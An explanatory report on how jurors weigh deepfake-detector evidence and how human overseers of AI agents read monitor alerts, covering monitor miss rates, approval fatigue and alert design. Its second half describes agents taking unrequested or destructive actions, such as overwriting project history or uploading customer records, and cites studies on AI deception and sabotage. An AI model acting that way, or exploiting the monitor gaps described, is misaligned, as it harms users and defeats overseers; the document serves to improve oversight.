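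In a second experiment, Thompson and Schumann had 73 students read both fallacies as arguments in a case. Of these students, 29% found the prosecutor's argument convincing and 69% found the defense attorney's convincing. Few students in the first experiment had committed the defense attorney's fallacy on their own, so a lawyer's argument may influence jurors more than their own arithmetic does.

The names of the two fallacies can be misleading when the evidence comes from a detector. A flag helps whichever side claims the recording is fake, and in a criminal trial that is often the defense. A defense lawyer could commit the prosecutor's fallacy by arguing that the tool flags only 10% of real recordings, so this one is 90% likely to be fake. The prosecutor could respond with the defense attorney's fallacy, arguing that the tool has wrongly flagged thousands of recordings, so jurors should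 ignore it.

### When weak support counts against

Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert's evidence supported guilt weakly, moderately or strongly. The expert expressed that strength either as a numerical likelihood ratio or in words. Participants changed their minds much less than Bayes' rule required. When the evidence supported guilt only weakly, they tended to think the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. This weak evidence effect was clearest when the expert used words.

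A second experiment, with 411 people, included evidence that favoured the defendant. Weak evidence of innocence didn't make people think guilt was more likely. Martire and colleagues suggest that people expect a prosecution expert to present strong evidence and treat anything weaker as a failure. That can be reasonable, since jurors may wonder why the laboratory didn't run a better test if it could have. But a likelihood ratio above 1 supports guilt, however slightly, so the expert's words alone should not have lowered anyone's estimate of guilt.

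This matters because many detectors would count as weak evidence. On a scale that British forensic scientists published in 2009, a ratio between 1 and 10 provides "weak or limited support". An expert who followed it would have to describe a flag from the detector with a ratio of 9 as limited support for the recording being fake. Some jurors might then become more confident that the recording is real, although the flag should have made them more suspicious.

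### Ratios, words and match probabilities

An expert can also report the random match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person would match. Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) compared this with numerical likelihood ratios and verbal equivalents. In their study, 541 people recruited online judged a case with either a DNA match or a shoeprint match.

Stronger DNA evidence produced more guilty verdicts in all three formats, but the strength of shoeprint evidence affected verdicts only when the expert gave a random match probability. Thompson and Newman calculated how much weight each participant should have given the evidence, allowing for that person's own view of the risk of coincidence, laboratory error or a frame-up. Participants gave DNA about the right weight and shoeprints too little. Fallacious interpretations of both were common. People seem to have a fixed idea of how good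 a forensic method is, which an unfamiliar number may not change.

Martire and colleagues (2014) gave 404 participants a burglary case and compared numbers, words, a table and a visual scale as ways of expressing likelihood ratios. Numbers brought participants' estimates closest to what the expert meant and were the most resistant to the weak evidence effect. Words alone also did badly in research on verbal probabilities outside court. However, Thompson and Newman's shoeprint result shows that a numerical ratio can leave verdicts unaffected.

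An expert could describe the same flag in any of these formats, and each invites a different mistake.

| Format | What the expert would say | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | "The tool flags 10% of real recordings." | "So this one is 90% likely to be fake." |
| Likelihood ratio | "A flag is nine times more probable if the recording is fake." | "So it is nine times more likely to be fake than real." |
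| Verbal scale | "The flag gives limited support for a fake." | "So it is probably real." |

The first two mistakes are the same error in different forms, since both are correct only for a juror who starts at even odds.

### From shoeprints to deepfakes

The false positive rate in the table resembles a random match probability, but jurors learn less from it. A suspect who left the DNA will almost certainly match, so jurors need little more than the probability of a chance match to weigh the result. A detector may miss many fakes, so jurors also need to know what share it catches. If the false positive rate is 10%, a flag multiplies the odds of a fake by 9 when the detector catches 90% of fakes, but only by 5 when it catches half. The difference is larger for a clean result, which divides those odds by 9 in the first case and by less than 2 in the second. Jurors who hear only that the software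 found no sign of manipulation can't tell which case applies.

A detector's score is rarely a likelihood ratio. A juror might take a score of 0.98 from OpenAI's discontinued text classifier to mean odds of 49 to 1, but AI texts were only 2.9 times as likely as human ones to score above 0.98. An expert can convert a calibrated score to a likelihood ratio by dividing the odds it implies by the odds that an item in the calibration data was fake. A score of 90% implies odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9 if half the items were fake and 36 if a fifth were. The expert therefore needs to know what share of the vendor's calibration data was fake.

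The ratio also depends on which two explanations are in dispute. In NewsGuard's test of five detectors, the tools flagged about 75% of heavily altered images, 63% of lightly retouched ones and 13% of untouched ones. If one side says that a photograph is untouched and the other says that someone added a weapon to it, the ratio for a flag is between 5 and 6. If the first side admits to brightening the photograph, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the flag does little to help jurors decide between the two explanations. An expert who quotes the larger figure in the second situation is using a comparison that doesn't apply, because neither side claims that the photograph is untouched.

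Lawyers can pick a detector for its result, just as people who post screenshots online can. If a party tries five detectors that each have a ratio of 9 and make unrelated errors, then reports only one that flagged the recording, that flag has a ratio of about 2.4. Jurors would need to know how many tools the party tried.

Jurors can also watch or listen to a disputed recording themselves, whereas they can't compare two DNA samples by eye. Their own judgment of the recording may not help them much, though. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, judged 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts. They did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They too readily accepted synthetic images and audio as real, and too readily dismissed real videos and texts as fake. Legal training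 didn't help, and participants were most confident about the kind of item they judged least accurately.

Earlier experiments found people fairly good at judging deepfake videos, so the result may depend on these 28 items or on newer generators. If it holds more widely, a juror's impression of how a recording looks or sounds has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change the odds that the recording is fake. The study tested people without a detector, so it didn't measure how much weight they would give a verdict that contradicted their own impression.

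### When an expert delivers the verdict

In court, jurors would normally hear about a detector from a forensic expert. *The End of Reality?* (2025), by NAPCO, a US association of court leaders, describes how such an expert combines AI detection systems with checks such as frame-by-frame and blink analysis, then gives an opinion on whether the evidence is authentic. The legal scholar Maura Grossman stresses in a Thomson Reuters article that even human experts can give only probabilities of authenticity.

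The expert's manner and credentials may influence jurors more than a detector's score. In September 2023, a British research project called TRUE recorded a fictional criminal trial about an airstrike in Yemen and showed it to mock jurors. The main evidence was a real video of the strike filmed by an ordinary person. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, the researchers transcribed the deliberations and found that jurors generally accepted the footage because they trusted the expert witness. Because the video was real, the exercise couldn't test whether jurors would have noticed if the expert had been wrong.

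No published experiment appears to have measured how a deepfake detector's score changes mock jurors' verdicts. The forensic studies suggest that jurors would generally give a detector's flag too little weight, but that some would give it far too much after hearing a persuasive argument. It is unknown whether jurors would see a detector as more like DNA or shoeprint evidence, and Thompson and Newman's results suggest that this could determine which format works for presenting the score.

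### Few cases so far

Courts have had little practice with deepfake challenges. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and 931 replied, a response rate of 45%. According to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, only 15 of them had ever seen a party challenge a recording or image as a deepfake. Two-thirds of those 15 had seen just one challenge in 2024 and 2025, and most of the challenges were in civil cases.

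The survey counted challenges, however, so it would have missed any deepfake that nobody suspected. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. But the public record contains no sign that a forensic examination exposed the recordings, and the people who write the evidence rules heard of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

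According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a civil case in September 2025 after concluding that a video of a witness was a deepfake, so no jury had to decide the matter. The case was one of the first known in which someone deliberately used a deepfake in court.

No reported case seems to have been decided on a deepfake detector's score. A witness at a January 2026 hearing had searched for cases in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). Such searches miss trials that produced no written opinion. Some organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the rule-makers that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. That output could include results from older technology such as facial recognition.

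### What the rules would let jurors hear

Under current US federal rules, an expert who relies on a detector must satisfy Rule 702, which requires the judge to find it more likely than not that the expert's methods are reliable before the jury hears the opinion. The rules are less clear about a police officer who uploads a recording to a website and reports the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a witness from telling jurors that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

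Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a first version for comment in August 2025 and a revised one in May 2026. Under the revision, a party that offers AI output without an expert witness would have to prove that the output meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. Ordinarily the party would need an expert to explain to the judge how the system works. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party would also have to give the other side advance notice.

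The committee's explanatory note lists factors a judge would usually consider, including whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it and whether its output can be reproduced. A commercial detector tested only on the vendor's private data would have difficulty meeting these criteria if the disputed file were a compressed phone recording. So would a chatbot such as Gemini, which gave The Intercept three different answers about one photograph.

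If the output still reached the jury without an expert, nobody could cross-examine it. The note advises judges to consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a warning might reduce blind trust, but it contains no error rates, so it can't help jurors tell a ratio of 9 from one of 900. Mock jurors already gave forensic evidence too little weight on average, and a general warning could lead jurors to give it even less.

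Critics disagree about whether the rule would keep bad evidence out. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued in February that the text then under discussion would let more unreliable testimony reach juries. The revision's presumption in favour of an expert partly meets that objection. Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, but its exceptions would still let some AI statements in. The committee considers hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with software.

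A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with disputed recordings. At present, the party offering a recording has to show only that a reasonable jury could find it authentic. Under the draft, an opponent who calls the recording a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. The party offering it would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

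| What a party wants the jury to hear | Current rules | Under the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion based on a detector | Allowed if the judge finds the method reliable | No change |
| A detector's verdict reported by a non-expert | No rule clearly prevents it | Allowed only with proof of reliability, ordinarily from an expert |
| A recording that the opponent merely calls fake | Allowed if a reasonable jury could find it genuine | No change |
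| A recording that the opponent has evidence is fake | Allowed if a reasonable jury could find it genuine | Allowed only if the judge finds it more likely authentic than not |

The draft doesn't specify whether a detector's flag alone would be enough evidence to start the inquiry. If it were, a party that tried enough detectors could often force an inquiry into a genuine recording. The judge would then face the same problem as jurors. Suppose one in 20 recordings challenged in this way is fake, and the only evidence of fabrication is a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9. The recording is still 68% likely to be authentic, so the jury should hear it. A judge who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would think it only 10% likely to be authentic and exclude it. If one in five challenged recordings were fake, the same flag would make this one 69% likely to be fake, and the judge would be right to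 exclude it.

The study of 1,783 adults proposes a somewhat different test. The party opposing the evidence would have to give a specific reason to suspect AI, and the other side would then have to prove the evidence is authentic. Judges would routinely consider detector results along with the file's origin and chain of custody, but would not treat any single tool as decisive.

Neither draft would stop a lawyer from hinting that nobody can trust video any more. The committee thinks existing rules can handle this. It cites a case in which a court refused to let a party demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in dispute.

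Neither draft is close to becoming law. Rule 707 drew more than 70 written comments, according to the May agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, and the committee then decided to consult technology experts before going further. It planned to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve because so few judges had encountered the problem. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the whole project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Until the current rules are replaced, judges will largely decide whether jurors hear a detector's verdict from someone who can't explain it.

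## How human overseers of AI read monitor alerts

Someone who oversees an AI agent may have to judge dozens of its actions in an afternoon, whereas a jury can spend days on one disputed recording. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that many overseers are also the agent's users. These overseers must decide whether the next step is safe while also wanting the job finished.

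### What reaches the reviewer

An alert usually shows the action an agent wants to take, such as a command or an email, often with a suspicion score and a written rationale. In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks its user for approval before doing anything consequential, without a monitor. In other systems, a monitor checks the agent's actions, and a person reviews only the ones it flags.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers both arrangements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that first quickly decides whether to allow an action, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task. The user has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

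Reviewing alerts like these differs from checking a photograph in three ways. Harmful actions can be so rare that most alerts are false, as in the earlier example of a million actions. The alerts also keep coming, so the result depends on how long the reviewer can stay attentive. Finally, an editor looks at the same picture as the detector, but an alert reviewer may have seen only the last step of an agent's work, while the monitor can process the full record in seconds.

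Unlike the monitor, the reviewer may know what the user wanted. Anthropic's monitor let through 17% of 52 overeager actions that agents had attempted in Anthropic employees' real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user who typed the request could immediately tell whether they had meant to allow that, if they read the approval prompt.

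### When the danger lies several steps back

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reviewer needs to know how earlier steps led to an agent's request. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

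They tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
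| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The extra information made people better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, not just more suspicious. Based on the approval rates in the table, d′, which measures this ability, rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the linked version. The linked version's advantage over the log, which only lists the steps, could be chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

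These figures probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice. Josephs and colleagues found that people miss more fakes when fakes are rare, and here half the requests were unsafe. Sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes. The linked statements were always correct, but the monitor that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

Prompts in everyday use often resemble the first row of the table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem in 31 of them. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" allows whatever that script contains to run.

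### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Since nobody can study every action this closely, a company might let the AI decide the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to people. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with fact-checking. Their reviewers judged sentences rather than an agent's actions, but there too, one AI system checked another's output and people reviewed part of the results.

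The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI checker searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, wrote out its reasoning and gave a label. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common label. Its confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that label, and was fairly well calibrated.

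The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, although it was worse at them than people were. They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives each group's individual accuracy on the 280 sentences if Jain and colleagues reported it. Otherwise, it gives the direction of any statistically significant change from working alone.

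| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Label alone | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
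| Label and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and label | 86% | Worse | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, label and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite labels | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Only the search results with selected evidence significantly raised overall accuracy. The label caused significant over-reliance when it came with the AI's confidence or its reasoning, but not when it appeared alone. The result for the label alone was close to the usual cut-off for significance, so it would be rash to call a bare label safe.

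People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and label were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, the figures imply, which is worse than chance. If every answer that matched the AI's counts as acceptance, d′, a measure of how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, was about 0.85 for people working alone, 0.95 for those who saw evidence, reasoning and label, and 1.2 for those who saw only the search results and evidence. Seeing evidence, reasoning and label together mostly made people agree with the AI more often, as explanations had in earlier experiments. The evidence helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

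People over-relied on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that its output could be misleading. Those who saw its confidence also knew it was low, since none of these sentences scored above 62%. People still over-relied on the AI when offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right, whereas larger payments had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

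Finally, Jain and colleagues gave the search results and evidence to 264 people, enough for a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's answers for the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

### What practice did to the benefit

The two-point gain over the unassisted combination is respectable, but the evidence may not account for all of it. People who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the final group, while the 89.3% came from the first round. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. They also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make a combined system look slightly better than it would on new material.

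Practice seems to have mattered a great deal. In a later round with the same pool of people, those working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's answers gave 90.3%, and adding the evidence raised this only to 90.5%. On the doubtful sentences, people who saw the AI's full output, with its label and confidence, did significantly worse than people without help (70.0% against 74.1%).

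A company that tests a display on new reviewers and then leaves it unchanged could therefore hold back its experienced ones. Nobody has followed the reviewers of an AI agent long enough to find out whether this happens. Reviewers of rare harms may improve more slowly than fact-checkers because they see few real cases.

### Nine kinds of question

The scheme works only if the confidence score finds the AI's mistakes and people can correct them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that neither happened often. They gave 1,886 questions from nine collections to GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and to more than 420 non-experts. The questions covered expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception.

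The researchers set aside one collection of questions that the model answered almost perfectly. On the rest, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between people and the model reached 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence predicted poorly which questions these were, and on the deception questions it did not predict them at all.

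That is bad news for monitoring, since deception is the closest of these subjects to an overseer's work. Still, people were right 83.3% of the time on the Hidden Agenda collection, compared with 81.7% for the model. People were better at noticing social manipulation, and the model was better at technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, a collection about sabotage by AI agents, the model did better overall, but people picked up warning signs familiar from everyday fraud. Xu and colleagues had no way of knowing which cases to send to people.

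They also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

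This result looks less encouraging than the evidence-only result from Jain and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues showed people two suggested answers with explanations, which are closer to the opposing arguments that Jain and colleagues found unhelpful than to plain search results. Xu and colleagues didn't test evidence alone, so it might still help against deception if someone can decide which evidence is relevant.

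In the other method, the model split each question into smaller parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This seemed to help with long documents and factual searches, but it made no difference on any of the three deception collections. There, the model split up the topic of the conversation. For a suspicious chat about gardening, it produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so a reviewer could answer every part correctly and still miss the deception.

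### Approval fatigue

Participants in these experiments knew that each case needed a judgement. Users of an agent, however, repeatedly see the same kind of prompt, and the right answer is nearly always yes. This can lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to what one is approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which more strongly suggests that they review prompts less carefully, though people may reject a safe plan just because they want something different. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need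 to get on with the work, so a tool shouldn't assume the user would want the same action again.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding study and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

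The testers' refusals would have added very little to the monitor. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, so stopping every command that either the testers or the monitor caught would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures call for caution because Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with its monitor, and because the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. The announcement also doesn't state whether the dangerous prompt came at a random time, so something other than fatigue may explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%. But fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. Those testers must have been inattentive, indifferent or unable to recognise the danger from the start.

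Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make their decisions more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action let about 40% of those seven go ahead. Another group first set standing rules, such as "never" or "ask me" for spending money or deleting things. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the seven actions went ahead.

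The rules themselves let few unrequested actions through. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so because someone approved them when asked. Perhaps people assumed their rules had already dealt with the worst cases, though Yan didn't test this. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case the experiment doesn't show what happens when a company cuts hundreds of alerts to a handful.

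Some users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 reports of problems to which automatic approval contributed.

### Shortcuts that developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put effort into instructions and plans before an agent started and into reviewing the results afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. One reason may be that they had broken their projects into small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

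When the developers reviewed the agent's results, they relied on four shortcuts. They took the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer said he had reviewed every line of a feature he released and "they looked legit," although he hadn't known the programming language a month earlier.

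These shortcuts save a lot of time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But each can miss errors. An agent can depart from a good plan, and tests check only what someone thought of testing. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, which is weak evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Several developers also found agents' code slow to review because they hadn't written it. On longer tasks, reviewers would have more to skim and would remember making fewer of the decisions.

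### How many alerts to send

If attention runs out, a monitor that sends more alerts can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer who catches every dangerous action until they reach a capacity of C alerts. After that their reliability falls by two percentage points per alert, to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after n alerts = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

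With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable after 45 alerts and falls to minimum reliability after 65. Turan applied this to 125 mostly difficult agent actions. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

The simulation shows what could happen when reviewers tire in this way, but not how quickly real people tire. It also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, and Anthropic's testers were nowhere near perfect even when they were fresh.

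Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.52, usually described as moderate. No people took part, so this is only weak evidence about human reviewers. If human reviewers disagree as much, some decisions that one company counts as mistakes would be correct under another company's rules.

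Fewer alerts can be better if reviewers recognise harmful actions more reliably in a short queue. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 5 of them harmful, and a company can choose between a monitor setting that produces a long queue of alerts and one that produces a short queue. Reviewers recognise half of the harmful actions in the long queue and 90% of those in the short one.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
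|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful actions flagged | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 10 |
| Total alerts | about 104 | about 14 |
| Flagged harmful actions that reviewers recognise | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 2.25 | 3.15 |

The strict setting stops more harmful actions although it flags fewer of them. The number stopped is the number of harmful actions × the detection rate × the share that reviewers recognise, so better recognition can outweigh a lower detection rate. If reviewers recognised 90% in both queues, the sensitive setting would stop more, at 4.05. If they recognise 90% in the strict setting's short queue, the strict setting stops more as long as they recognise less than 70% in the sensitive setting's long queue.

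A longer queue also leaves reviewers less time for each alert. At 33 seconds per alert, the median for linked evidence in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the long queue takes almost an hour to review and the short one takes less than eight minutes. A reviewer with an hour could spend four minutes on each alert in the short queue.

The example is weak because recognition may not differ this much. The refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fell by about two-thirds over a session, which is more than enough to make the strict setting better, but people in Yan's experiment became no more careful when they had fewer prompts. A company would have to measure how well its own reviewers recognise harmful actions, for instance by planting test cases. The strict setting also leaves 1.5 harmful actions that no reviewer sees. If one of those could be disastrous, maximising the number of harmful actions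 stopped is the wrong goal, and the company might use a lower threshold for irreversible actions.

Anthropic's monitor presents a similar choice, with real figures. Its quick check alone wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones, while both checks together wrongly flag 0.4% and miss 17%. If 5 of 10,000 actions were harmful, adding the second check would remove about 810 of 850 false alarms but miss about half a harmful action more on average. People reviewing the alerts would still catch more harmful actions with both checks if the extra false alarms from the quick check alone reduced the share of flagged harmful actions they recognised by more than about a ninth. That threshold is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases.

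### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

The experiments suggest that some of these abilities are easier to provide than others. A company can give a reviewer a stop button, but warnings didn't keep the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues from following wrong labels. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less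 likely and less severe. By that standard, a record that someone approved each action is very little evidence that oversight works. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Whether the requirement applies depends on what a system is used for, so an agent isn't covered just because it acts on its own. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for stand-alone systems in these areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

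## Ways of presenting a verdict that help its reader

A company can start improving oversight by redesigning its alerts. Suppose an employee asks an agent for a report on late deliveries. A monitor pauses an upload by the agent and asks a reviewer to allow or block it. The alert reads "Risk 0.93: likely data theft", and a fluent paragraph below it explains that the agent took customer records it didn't need, compressed them to avoid notice and tried to send them to an outside server.

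Nobody seems to have tested a complete redesign of such an alert. Researchers have tested some of its parts, mostly in other settings such as medicine and teaching, so some of the changes below have much better support than others.

### Saying what the monitor measured

The word "theft" in the heading implies intent, but the monitor only read a log and rated how suspicious the upload looked. A more accurate heading would be "Flagged: upload of customer data to an outside address", with a note that 0.93 is a suspicion rating, not a probability.

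Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested a similar change of wording in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Some participants got advice from an AI that the researchers had biased against African-American and Muslim men. When its advice to clinicians read "should call for police help", their odds of calling the police were about 50% higher for these men than for others. When the same AI only flagged a call "for risk of violence", the men's race and religion made no clear difference.

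The milder wording also reduced the effect of good advice. A recommendation from an unbiased AI multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.6. For non-experts, the unbiased flag had no clear effect. A descriptive heading may therefore make reviewers slower to block a real leak, but it is a guess that reviewers would respond as the clinicians did.

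### Putting the logged actions first

The rebuilt alert opens with what happened:

- 14:02: The employee asks for a report on late deliveries.
- 14:05: The agent copies 3,200 customer records, including home addresses.
- 14:06: The agent compresses the copy into one file.
- 14:07: The agent asks to upload the file to an address outside the company.

The best-supported change is to show readers the evidence behind a verdict. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, evidence alone raised people's accuracy, while adding the AI's reasoning and label led them to follow its mistakes. In the experiment with approval prompts, reviewers who saw the relevant steps and their effect approved far fewer unsafe requests than those who saw a short description.

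If the monitor selects which four lines of a long log to show, it may leave out the line in which the employee approved the address, so the full log should be one click away. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can look ineffective simply because the interface hid the evidence.

### Giving the record behind the score

A score of 0.93 means little until the reviewer knows how similar alerts turned out. The rebuilt alert could read: "Of the last 200 alerts scored 0.90 to 0.95, 14 were real leaks, 171 were harmless and 15 are unresolved." Counts are generally easier to use than percentages. In this example, between 7% and 14.5% of the alerts were real leaks, depending on the unresolved cases, which is far below 93%.

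The accuracy of the counts depends on how well earlier alerts were investigated. If reviewers let leaks through and the company recorded them as harmless, the next alert will look safer than it is. Counting only properly investigated cases avoids this but may leave too few to be useful.

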